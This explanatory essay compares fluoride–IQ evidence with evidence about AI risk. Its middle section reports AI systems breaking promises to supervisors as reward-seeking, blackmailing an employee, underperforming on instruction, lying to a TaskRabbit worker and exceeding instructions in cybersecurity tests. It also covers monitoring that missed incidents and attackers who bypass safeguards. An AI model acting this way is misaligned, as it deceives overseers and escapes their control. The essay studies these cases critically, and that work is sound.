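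Taylor and colleagues estimated how much IQ changes with each additional milligram of fluoride per litre, first using all the data and then only exposures below 4, 2 and 1.5 mg/L. The table gives their estimates in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Exposures included | Water, all studies | Water, better studies | Urine, all studies | Urine, better studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
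| All | −0.15 (−0.20 to −0.11) | −0.21 (−0.33 to −0.09) | −0.15 (−0.23 to −0.07) | −0.13 (−0.23 to −0.03) |
| Below 4 mg/L | −0.22 (−0.27 to −0.17) | −0.23 (−0.34 to −0.11) | −0.20 (−0.31 to −0.08) | −0.13 (−0.23 to −0.03) |
| Below 2 mg/L | −0.18 (−0.40 to 0.03) | −0.33 (−0.53 to −0.13) | −0.08 (−0.15 to −0.005) | −0.08 (−0.15 to −0.002) |
| Below 1.5 mg/L | 0.05 (−0.36 to 0.45) | −0.32 (−0.91 to 0.26) | −0.08 (−0.15 to −0.003) | −0.08 (−0.15 to −0.002) |

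For water, the link is clear in the top two rows. Below 1.5 mg/L, the estimate from all studies is close to zero, but its interval runs from a loss of 5.4 IQ points per mg/L to a gain of 6.8, which is too wide to show whether there is harm or benefit. The estimate from the better studies still suggests harm at that level, but it comes from only three studies with 879 children, and its interval is even wider.

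Taylor and colleagues correctly call that last result an "inverse" association, since the estimate is negative, and they state in their discussion that it was not statistically significant. Someone who reads only the summary at the top of the paper will learn that the better studies found an inverse association below 1.5 mg/L, but not that chance could easily explain it.

The urine results are more worrying, because even in the bottom row their intervals exclude zero, though only just. Urine reflects fluoride from every source, including food and toothpaste, so it is a better measure of total dose. For the same reason, 1.5 mg/L in urine does not correspond to 1.5 mg/L in tap water.

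Thirteen studies measured fluoride in individual children or their mothers. Their combined estimate was a loss of 1.63 IQ points for each extra mg/L of fluoride in urine, or 1.14 points in the better studies. A parent wouldn't notice such a difference in one child. But if a whole population lost 1.63 points, the share of people with an IQ below 70 would rise from about 2.3% to 2.9%, assuming IQ scores follow the usual bell curve.

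### What the critics said and how the scientists replied

Critics objected that most of the studies were poor, and that something other than fluoride might explain the lower scores. Many of the studies were done in places where children may also have taken in arsenic, lead or coal smoke. The scientists answered a dozen such objections in *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children's IQ* (Taylor, Eftim and colleagues, 2025).

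They point out that 19 of the 22 better studies also found lower IQ with more fluoride, so the weak studies did not create the pattern. They had rated 17 of those 22 as dealing adequately with other possible causes. They also respond to the complaint that many studies measured fluoride and IQ at the same time. Researchers often included only children who had lived in the area since birth or whose teeth showed fluorosis, they say, so these children had been exposed to fluoride before their IQ was tested.

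These are good replies to doubts about whether the link exists at high doses, but they are less reassuring about its size. The weak studies found a difference of 7.8 IQ points and the better ones 2.9, so poor methods may well have exaggerated the effect even if they did not create it.

Reviewers also disagree about which studies are better. Moore and Glenny describe a Canadian study of fluoride in infant formula that toxicologists rated as high quality in two reviews. In two government reviews, one Irish and one Canadian, reviewers used the standards of evidence-based medicine and rated it as low quality. Their reasons included low participation, many families dropping out, and too little adjustment for the mother's IQ. Other studies split the reviewers in the same way. Whether the link "persists in high-quality studies" therefore depends partly on the profession of the reviewers who rated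 them.

### From high doses to low ones

Suppose a town raises the fluoride in its water from 0.2 to 0.7 mg/L, an increase of 0.5. The slope for all the water studies was 0.15 standard deviations per mg/L. If it holds all the way down, children in that town lose about one IQ point:

0.15 × 15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1

Fluoride may be harmless to the brain below some threshold, or the harm may shrink in proportion to the dose. Studies of water at 3 or 5 mg/L cannot show which is true, because a straight line and a curve that flattens at low doses can both fit the high-dose data.

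Taylor and colleagues tried straight and curved models. For all the drinking-water studies together, a curve fitted slightly better, but they reported the straight line because the difference was small and a line is easier to interpret. The straight line is a sensible summary of their data but a poor basis for predicting what happens at 0.7 mg/L.

The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the European Union, had the same difficulty. Its *Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025) concluded that children whose water has more than 1.5 mg/L of fluoride have lower IQs. Below that level, some studies of pregnant women and their children had found a link and others had not, and the agency's experts called this evidence inconclusive.

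The researchers used 1.5 mg/L as their reference point, but they lacked the data to model how the effect changes with dose, and they warned that nobody knows exactly where harm begins. Study results are consistent above 1.5 mg/L, but that figure may have little to do with the level at which fluoride starts to affect the brain.

The experts derived from this a safe intake of 3.3 milligrams a day for pregnant women, counting fluoride from every source. A woman who drinks two litres a day gets 3 milligrams from water at 1.5 mg/L, which leaves 0.3 milligrams for tea, food and toothpaste. She gets 1.4 milligrams from water at 0.7 mg/L. The experts therefore judged that the European legal limit of 1.5 mg/L does not protect people well enough, though more than 97% of the water samples they had were below 0.7 mg/L.

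Supporters and critics of fluoridation have both gone beyond "inconclusive". Rugg-Gunn and colleagues write that below 1.5 mg/L "there is no risk to health", which treats a lack of consistent evidence as evidence of safety. In their reply to critics, Taylor and colleagues stress that the best studies still show an inverse association below 1.5 mg/L, but do not repeat that the result for water was not significant.

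### Two large studies that found no harm

*Childhood fluoride exposure and cognition across the life course* (Warren, Rumore and colleagues, 2025) addressed this gap by studying people who drank water with ordinary fluoride levels. It used data from High School and Beyond, a survey that has followed a representative sample of American pupils into middle age. The sample had 26,820 students, according to *New study finds US fluoride exposure linked to better adolescent cognitive performance* in ADA News, the American Dental Association's own news service.

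PsyPost's *Large-scale U.S. study links water fluoridation to slightly improved cognitive development* reports that pupils with more childhood exposure to fluoride did very slightly better at school, and that there was no significant difference in their mental abilities at around 60. These results do not establish that fluoride makes children cleverer, because fluoridated towns may differ from others in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. Small remaining differences could just as easily hide a small harm.

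The study had two other weaknesses. It used school achievement instead of IQ, and it assumed that pupils had spent their whole childhood in the town where they went to high school. Warren's team addressed both in *Municipal water fluoridation, adolescent IQ, and cognition across the life course* (Warren, Rumore and colleagues, 2026), which used data from the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study. That study has followed 10,317 people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. Their schools had given them IQ tests, and researchers tested their thinking again at about 53, 64, 72 and 80. For most of them, census records also showed where they had lived at ages 1 and 11.

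Warren and colleagues grouped the participants by when they first had fluoride in their water. A group of 3,614 had none by age 14. Another 2,595 had it from birth, because a well in their county naturally contained enough, and the rest had it from about age 8 or 14, when their town began to fluoridate. After adjusting for family income, parents' education and similar differences, the researchers found no sign that fluoride had lowered IQ at 16 or mental ability later. Two of the 45 comparisons were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce.

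The study was large enough for its basic uncertainty to be small. Imagine that the 10,317 people formed two equal groups of about 5,150, one with fluoride and one without. With a standard deviation of 15, the 95% interval around the difference in their average IQs is:

±1.96 × 15 × √(1/5,150 + 1/5,150) ≈ ±0.6 points

The actual groups were unequal, with 3,614 people without fluoride and 6,703 with it, but the interval is still about 0.6 points either way. For the comparison between people who had fluoride from birth and people who never had it, the interval is about 0.8 points either way. An estimate near zero with an interval of 0.6 points either way would rule out the loss of 1.1 points that the straight line predicts.

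But the formula treats every person as an independent piece of evidence, and people in the same town are not independent. They share schools, employers and water, so a town with an unusually good school can shift hundreds of scores at once. Statisticians correct for this with a design effect, which depends on the size of the clusters and on how alike their members are. Suppose, for illustration, that each town contributed 50 people and that 5% of the variation in IQ lay between towns:

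1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45

The interval widens by the square root of this factor, from 0.6 to about 1.1 points. The true figure may be lower, because Warren and colleagues also adjusted for the average family background at each school, which removes some of the differences between towns.

Errors in estimating fluoride intake weaken the study further. The researchers inferred intake from records of wells and town supplies rather than measuring it, and a child in a county with one fluoride-rich well may have drunk from another. If a fifth of the people in each group belonged in the other, the measured difference would be only 60% of the true one, because 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. A range of 1.1 points in the measured difference would then correspond to about 1.8 points in the true effect, so a loss of 1.1 points would be possible.

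When critics said that urine is an unreliable measure of exposure, Taylor and colleagues defended their studies by replying that random errors usually hide a link and rarely create one. By the same reasoning, a positive finding is more credible and a null result less so. This applies to Warren's records at least as much as to urine samples.

The Wisconsin pupils also grew up before fluoride toothpaste was common, so their total dose may have been lower than a child's today. The sample includes only people who finished high school, so it leaves out some of those who would have had the lowest scores.

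Even so, this is the best evidence so far on American water at ordinary fluoride levels, and it counts against a large effect. If fluoridation lowered children's IQ by 5 points, a study of this size would almost certainly have shown it. Warren told Science News, in *Fluoride in U.S. drinking water does not reduce IQ*, that "the claim about IQ just doesn't hold up". That conclusion is fair for a loss of several points but too strong for a loss of one.

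The American Dental Association went at least as far when ADA News' *New research reaffirms recommended fluoride levels do not negatively affect IQ* presented the study as confirmation that recommended levels do not harm intelligence. The association used a null result much as the IAOMT had used the Cochrane interval, by reporting the middle of the range as if it were the whole range.

### Pregnancy and other new questions

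Warren's team had no measure of mothers' fluoride intake during pregnancy, when the brain may be most sensitive. *Association Between Maternal Fluoride Exposure During Pregnancy and IQ Scores in Offspring*, a 2019 Canadian study by Green and colleagues, added to concern about this exposure. Children aged three and four had lower IQs if their mothers had more fluoride exposure in pregnancy, although the families' water was at recommended levels. Critics replied that the data came from a project not designed to study fluoride. When Taylor and colleagues combined three studies of pregnancy, they found a loss of 1.70 IQ points per mg/L of fluoride in urine, with a confidence interval from a loss of 4.23 to a gain of 0.84.

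In August 2026, a large American study by Katrina Simon of Columbia University and colleagues addressed the question directly. It estimated the fluoride in the public water where the mothers of 2,514 children had lived while pregnant. According to a release by Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), each additional 0.5 mg/L above 0.675 mg/L was associated with a score 3.36 points lower on tests of fluid cognition, which covers problem-solving, memory and attention. The study found no such link for vocabulary and other learned knowledge.

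The release describes 0.675 mg/L as near the recommended level, which sounds alarming. But this is the point at which the estimated decline begins, so the estimated loss at 0.7 mg/L itself is very small:

3.36 × (0.7 − 0.675) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.2 points

The same formula gives a loss of 5.5 points at 1.5 mg/L. The result is therefore more informative about water well above the target than about ordinary fluoridation. AEGIS Dental Network's *Prenatal fluoride exposure may be linked to lower fluid reasoning* adds that in another of the team's models, the link became statistically significant only above 1.107 mg/L. Only 17% of the children were at 0.7 mg/L or more, and the link weakened when the researchers corrected for who was in the sample. Simon's team concluded that the legal limit of 4 mg/L may not adequately protect children's development.

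Researchers have also studied harms that earlier reviews hardly considered. *Prenatal Water Fluoride Exposure and Children's Behavioral Problems* (Hernandez, Nigra and colleagues, 2026), which Simon co-authored, used the same American research programme as Simon's own study. The researchers expected to find more emotional and behavioural problems among children whose mothers had more fluoride in their water, but they found no link in 5,520 children.

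Krebs and colleagues studied the birth weights of nearly 11.5 million babies born from 1968 to 1988, comparing counties before and after they fluoridated with counties that had not. The average baby weighed about 3,337 grams, and the estimated effect of fluoridation was a change of half a gram, with an interval from a loss of 4.75 grams to a gain of 3.70. Because different water systems can serve one county, fluoridation reached on average only another 32% of a county's people, which would dilute any effect. The researchers repeated the analysis for counties with more than 90% coverage and again found no effect. This is a strong result, but birth weight is only a rough guide to brain development, and a child born at a normal weight could still lose an IQ point.

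In November 2026, Irish researchers reported on 2,495 older adults whose past addresses they had matched with fluoride records going back to 1964. Scores on cognitive tests did not differ significantly among people with low, moderate and high exposure. Neuroscience News (2026) ran the headline *Water Fluoridation Does Not Impair Brain Function*, but the study tested only older adults, and the dispute is mostly about young children.

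Each new outcome is a reasonable thing to study, and each gives the dispute somewhere else to go. It also creates another chance of a false alarm. Suppose fluoride at 0.7 mg/L is completely harmless, and researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold. The chance that at least one will look significant is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Opponents can then cite the one positive result, and supporters the 19 null ones.

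Bigger studies of the same outcome would help, but slowly. Halving an interval takes four times as many people, so reducing Wisconsin's basic 0.6 points to 0.3 would take about 41,000. The high-dose studies still give people a sensible reason to suspect a small effect at low doses. Researchers can keep lowering the largest loss they could have missed, but never to zero, so voters and officials still have to decide how small a possible loss they will accept.

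## How evidence about AI risk differs in kind

Fluoride researchers are trying to measure how much harm, if any, one substance does at one dose. Like fluoride research, AI risk research has official reviews, admitted gaps and experts who interpret the same results differently. But AI researchers work under very different conditions from toxicologists, which make some questions much easier to answer and others impossible.

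### Models change faster than anyone can study them

The fluoride ions in Grand Rapids' water in 1945 were identical to those in a city's water today. Warren's team could therefore learn something about children now by studying people who left high school in 1957, even though toothpaste and diets have changed.

AI developers replace their models within months. In June 2026 the evaluation group METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. Mythos 5 sometimes misread complicated instructions, but it also solved tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved. The tasks were too easy to reveal a limit, and METR concluded that it would have to write harder ones. By the middle of August Anthropic had two successors in-house, and its staff were using the more capable one, Model 2, heavily,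 according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). On September 1 METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Mythos 5.1.

Reassurances go out of date just as quickly. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk of misalignment in that summer's models contributing to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" again in February 2026 and raised it to "low" in August, a change that SiliconANGLE attributes to recent cybersecurity incidents. Each rating covered different models, so the ratings, unlike Cochrane's reviews of fluoridation, can't be read as repeated measurements of one quantity.

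Some evidence about one AI model does carry over to later ones. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic meant its first assessment to cover future models within a specified scope. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the company's experience with earlier models as one reason to trust the new ones. That is sensible as long as a new model resembles its predecessors. But the report lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If they do, a long record of good behavior by earlier models is much weaker evidence that a new one is safe.

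### Nobody has lived through the worst case

Toxicologists know what too much fluoride does because people have drunk it. They have examined patients with skeletal fluorosis and children with pitted teeth, and the argument about 0.7 mg/L starts from those known harms at higher doses.

For AI catastrophe, researchers have to extrapolate upwards from small incidents, laboratory demonstrations and today's models to what a much more capable system would do. No population has lived with such a system. There is also no agreed unit of dose. Benchmark scores measure what a model can do, but nobody has a curve that relates them to deaths.

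An assessment of this kind of risk is therefore an argument. Anthropic built its August case on misalignment from eight numbered claims. It argued, for instance, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Other claims concern undetected misalignment. The company called severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour "very unlikely", and judged it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

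How reassuring that is depends on the numbers a reader attaches to the words. Suppose "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 70%. The chance of a catastrophe by this route is then:

0.02 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.6%

A reader who takes the same words to mean 5% and 55% gets almost four times as much:

0.05 × (1 − 0.55) ≈ 2.3%

Both readings are reasonable English, and no survey of exposed people can settle which is closer. (Anthropic's claims also have to cover every important route to disaster, and the company argues separately, as Claim 7, that they do.)

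Forecasts of such a catastrophe have a similar weakness. Forecasters can build a track record on nearer and smaller events, but skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores may not extend to unprecedented events. If the catastrophe happens, forecasters will learn how accurate they were too late to help anyone.

Laboratory demonstrations are the firmest of the three kinds of evidence because they rest on direct observation. They play a role like that of animal experiments in toxicology, and researchers borrow the biologists' term "model organism" for an AI model deliberately trained to misbehave. But toxicologists extrapolate between established species whose relation to each other is stable, while AI researchers use an early, weak model to predict the behaviour of a later, stronger one in the same family.

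### Developers hold most of the evidence

Researchers can study fluoride without permission from the CDC or the American Dental Association. Taylor's team, for instance, could pool studies from several countries. But anyone who wants to study an unreleased AI model needs the developer's consent and has to accept its terms.

METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, all supplied by Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

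METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's main reassurance claim examined the argument in more depth, and it is the clearest example of what an outsider can and cannot establish. Anthropic had claimed in August that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, as of July, was low. The three METR researchers' best guess was that Anthropic was right (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

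They agreed that the risk was low mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. That assurance weakens with each more capable model, and METR had been unable to find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities even in June.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This second complaint is more serious than a disagreement about the rating, because a test that would give a reassuring result whether the risk was high or low provides almost no evidence about the risk.

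Some invented numbers show how much it matters. Say a reader starts out 80% sure that the risk is low. A good method of assessment would report "low" 95% of the time when the risk really is low and only 10% of the time when it is high. After a report of "low", the reader should be 97% sure:

0.8 × 0.95 ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10) ≈ 97%

If the method would also have reported "low" 80% of the time when the risk was high, the same report should barely move the reader:

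0.8 × 0.95 ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80) ≈ 83%

METR had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples did not change METR's best guess about the overall risk, which rested on the models' limited abilities, but they weakened the part of Anthropic's argument that relies on catching misbehaviour in time.

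No reviewer of fluoridation was in that position. Paul Connett could read the published studies, even though he and Doull's committee disagreed about what they meant.

Jurkovic and colleagues described the October review as "relatively lightweight." They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not check the underlying data. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments, and none altered its conclusions.

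Outsiders are getting more access. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same use of internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and that it could not veto the risk analysis they publish. Three weeks later METR published two documents based on this kind of high-access work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

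The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, because if the danger comes partly from a race, publishing the details could make it worse. But readers still have to take METR's word for evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen, and METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

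Private evidence can be unflattering to the developer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, discusses lapses that include a case of unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Outside pressure can also change a report. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and said it expected the company to revise the public version. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But no outsider yet has the ordinary scientific freedom to pick a question the developer would prefer nobody asked and answer it without the developer's help.

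### Experiments on copies of the same model

In other ways, AI researchers are much better off than fluoride researchers. Warren's team could only adjust for differences between towns and families, because nobody can raise the same child twice with different amounts of fluoride. An AI researcher can copy a model exactly, change one thing, and run both copies on the same task hundreds of times. The results still need careful interpretation, since a model may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

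Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this advantage well in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training reinforces whatever scores highly. Developers hope this produces a model that does what they want, but it might produce one that does whatever it believes the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, the two models give identical outputs, so no one can tell them apart by observing those outputs.

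The team from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore tested the two motives against each other. They trained two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 model on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents stated the reverse. The team then gave both copies a programming task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If the invented claims about the grader made no difference, both copies should have broken the promise about equally often.

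They repeated this with versions of o3 from early and late in one long training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke the promise, based on about 300 trials for each figure.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

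Each figure comes from 300 trials, so the margin of error is about 7 points either way on the early difference and 5 on the late one. The difference grew by far more than chance would explain. During training, the model became much more responsive to what it had learned about its grader.

Two further checks strengthen the finding. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as which of two equivalent programming styles to use, across 14 sets of coding tasks. The shift towards the grader grew during training when the invented documents set the grader against users or developers, but little changed when they set two other parties against each other. The researchers then tried their method on a model already trained to cheat its tests, in which a good measure should detect a lot of reward-seeking. The average shift towards the grader was 86 points in that model, compared with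 33 in the ordinary one.

The experiment establishes that this kind of training can increase reward-seeking. A comparably well-controlled result about fluoride and the brain would need pairs of identical children. The experiment does not show how often a released product breaks promises. The versions of o3 had no safety training, the beliefs came from fake documents, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. Outsiders can't repeat the main result because OpenAI hasn't released those versions of o3, but they can repeat the part about the cheating model, whose parent, gpt-oss-120b, is free to download.

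Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that much of the earlier research in this area was far less careful. The twelve researchers, all at the UK's AI Security Institute, examined studies of "scheming", where an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compared these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

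A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers who loved their animals collected such moments and seldom asked how many would occur by chance. Then Herb Terrace, a Columbia University psychologist who had hoped to use his own chimp as an interpreter, recorded and counted every exchange. He found the trainers had been cueing the signs without knowing it. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

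Summerfield and colleagues complained that much of the research on scheming rested on anecdotes, that many studies lacked a hypothesis or a control condition, that the theory behind them was vague, and that researchers described the results in exaggerated language. One of their examples is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a test meant to keep bots out. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser, and the full transcript is not public.

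Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about experimental controls applies most widely. In a well-known paper on models that hide their abilities, the researchers had told the models to underperform, so the result might show only that models follow instructions. In another experiment a model blackmailed an employee, but the researchers had written the scenario to close off other ways to reach the goal. A model that wavers between finishing a task and obeying an order to shut down can easily lead to headlines about resisting control. They point out that a model might waver in the same way over conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend, which nobody would call a threat to humanity.

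They also thought that researchers who worry about AI might see what they fear, as the ape researchers saw what they hoped for. Philip Sutton made a similar complaint about the examining dentists in the early fluoridation trials, but he was questioning a claim of reassurance. In the AI case, a government body whose job is to investigate the danger raised the same objection to evidence for the danger.

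Some of the criticised researchers had already answered part of the criticism. Those who studied deceptive stock trading wrote that they were offering an "existence proof" and not estimating how often such behaviour happens. This defence is fair, because one genuine example is enough to refute the claim that a model never deceives. An anecdote becomes misleading only when somebody treats it as a rate. Summerfield and colleagues themselves denied that scheming was impossible or even unlikely in future, and praised the field for releasing its code and data.

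Højmark's experiment, a year later, avoids most of these faults. It has criteria for reward-seeking set in advance, compares two matched conditions and reports rates. Højmark uses the word "beliefs" about a model, which Summerfield's team might dislike, but the measurement is just as useful to a reader who thinks only that some documents changed some outputs.

Some evidence now also comes from outside invented scenarios. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs of the institute's own cybersecurity tests and affected real people and organisations. The rate is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. Exceeding instructions is not the same as scheming, which also requires concealment and a goal of the model's own. But the assessment counts these cases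 against the total number of runs, a practice Terrace introduced to the study of apes.

### How much a clean record proves

Developers would rather report that a model passed all its tests. A run of successes puts an easily calculated upper limit on how often the model fails.

Suppose a model fails at random with some fixed probability p each time somebody uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

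(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in more than 30 cases. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out only a death rate above about 3%.

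| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

After 1,000 clean tests, then, a model could still fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. That is an upper limit, and the true number may well be zero. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million clean trials, and ruling out a rate above one in a billion takes about three billion. A million uses is not many for a popular AI model, and even a single failure may be unacceptable if the harm is grave enough.

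The trials also have to be independent. If the 1,000 tests consist of 20 scenarios run 50 times each, and the model handles every run of a scenario the same way, the testers have only 20 independent results, and their upper limit is about 14% instead of 0.3%. Real tests fall somewhere between those extremes, for the same reason that 10,317 pupils from Wisconsin provide less information than 10,317 unrelated people.

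The testers also have to notice the failures. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ n. This is a practical worry because Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access to outside systems missed an incident that was discovered only when the company was gathering material for METR (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)).

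The limit no longer applies when the model changes, because the calculation assumes a fixed p and a new model has its own. A thousand clean tests of the old model limit the new one's failure rate only if someone can show that the new one fails no more often, which is usually the point in dispute. Højmark's results show that p can change quickly even within a single training run. In trials where the grader was said to reward finishing the task, the early version of o3 broke its promise 40% of the time and the late version 87%, so an estimate based on the early version would have been less than half the late version's actual rate.

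A change in how people use the model has the same effect. Suppose 99% of real use resembles the 1,000 clean tests and 1% is of some kind that nobody tested. The tests place no limit on failures in that 1%, so in the worst case the model fails there every time:

0.99 × 0.003 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1.3%

The limit rises from 3,000 failures in a million uses to about 13,000, and nearly all of the increase comes from the small untested portion. Attackers make matters worse because they look for a request that works and send it again, whereas the formula assumes that requests are sent at random.

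Developers can reply that they don't rely on a single barrier. If two safeguards each pass 1,000 tests without a failure and fail independently, the chance that both fail at once is at most 0.003 × 0.003, or 9 in a million. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying two cautious limits produces an even more cautious one, so the true figure is probably lower still. But the safeguards aren't independent if one trick gets past both. The second then adds no protection, and the limit is back at 3,000 in a million.

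### Harm that nobody can undo

A town that changes its mind about fluoride can switch off the equipment. Teeth that are already stained will stay stained, and any IQ points children may have lost will not come back, but children born later will grow up without added fluoride. The town can also learn from the change, because dentists can compare children born before and after it.

A developer can stop some AI harms by taking a faulty model offline or repairing it. But it can't recall a model that other people have downloaded, and nobody could reverse the release of a deadly pathogen designed with AI help. In Anthropic's August argument, one claim covers reversible threats from models in use inside the company, and another covers irreversible ones.

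Almost everything scientists know about fluoride's harms comes from people who swallowed it in water from a well or a town's supply. Scientists noticed the damage afterwards, counted it and proposed limits. That method is useless for a harm that ends civilisation or permanently removes people's control over AI, because by the time anyone clearly observed the harm, it would be too late to set limits.

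Sceptics can fairly answer that this argument applies too widely, since people can imagine an irreversible disaster from almost any new technology. A disaster is not more likely because it would be permanent, and anyone who claims there is a danger still has to explain how a particular system could cause the harm. Evidence about abilities is most useful here, which is why METR's judgement that the July models were not capable enough was a real, if temporary, reason for calm.

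Smaller accidents may also come first and serve as warnings. If dangerous behaviour grows gradually, researchers will see it in mild forms, as they did in the cybersecurity tests, and have time to respond. They will not have that time if it appears suddenly in a model already capable of doing lasting damage. No experiment on present models can establish which will happen.

### Which gaps research can close

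A well-designed experiment can measure how often a particular model does something in a given setting. It can also show whether a training method makes the behaviour more common, as Højmark's did. Testers can also investigate the doubts about Anthropic's monitoring by planting known misbehaviour among ordinary records and counting how much of it the monitors catch. If the monitors caught all of 300 planted cases, the rule of three would put their miss rate below about 1%, at least for misbehaviour like the planted cases.

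METR has read evidence that the public has not. Because that evidence already exists, Anthropic could close much of the gap without a new study, either by publishing more or by letting a second outside group check METR's work.

Researchers can narrow the gap between what they know about one model and what they can predict about the next. They can write down in advance how a behaviour will change with more training, then check the prediction against the new model. A series of correct predictions would justify some trust in the next one, but it would not rule out the sudden change that Anthropic lists as a limitation.

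Researchers cannot measure the failure rate of a model that nobody has built or a use that nobody has thought of, or the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened. Reviewers of AI risk will therefore keep listing these gaps, however much good research appears between reports. Fluoride reviewers, by contrast, could ask for studies of ordinary tap water in 2006 and have several large ones twenty years later.

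## How expert dissent turns public support into rejection

Pollsters often found a large majority in favour of fluoridation before a town's campaign began, but after a few weeks of public argument the town frequently voted no. This puzzled the social scientists of the 1950s and 1960s, who mostly regarded fluoridation as an obvious good, and they wrote dozens of studies to explain it.

Chadwick, Lamia and Zaro-Moore, who reviewed this research for the CDC, report that American communities held 1,009 referendums on fluoridation between 1950 and 1967 and adopted it in 41% of them. Supporters won 36% of the 150 votes from 1980 to 1988 and 59% of the 32 votes from 1989 to 1994.

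Councils and other governing bodies were much more likely than voters to support fluoridation, with about three-quarters of their decisions between 1980 and 1988 going in its favour. But councillors tend to pass the question to voters once it has become controversial, so the hard cases go to referendums. The difference between councillors' and voters' views is therefore probably smaller than the difference in their decisions.

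Voters in Portland, Oregon, rejected fluoridation by 60% to 40% in 2013, despite official support for it. *Score one for the antiscience cranks in Portland on fluoridation* (2013), a Respectful Insolence blog post hostile to the opponents, quotes a news report on the referendum. All five city commissioners had voted for fluoridation, and its supporters had raised three times as much money as its opponents. Voters had approved fluoridation once, in 1978, when the coach of the city's basketball team was the public face of the campaign, but they repealed the decision two years later, before any fluoride reached the water.

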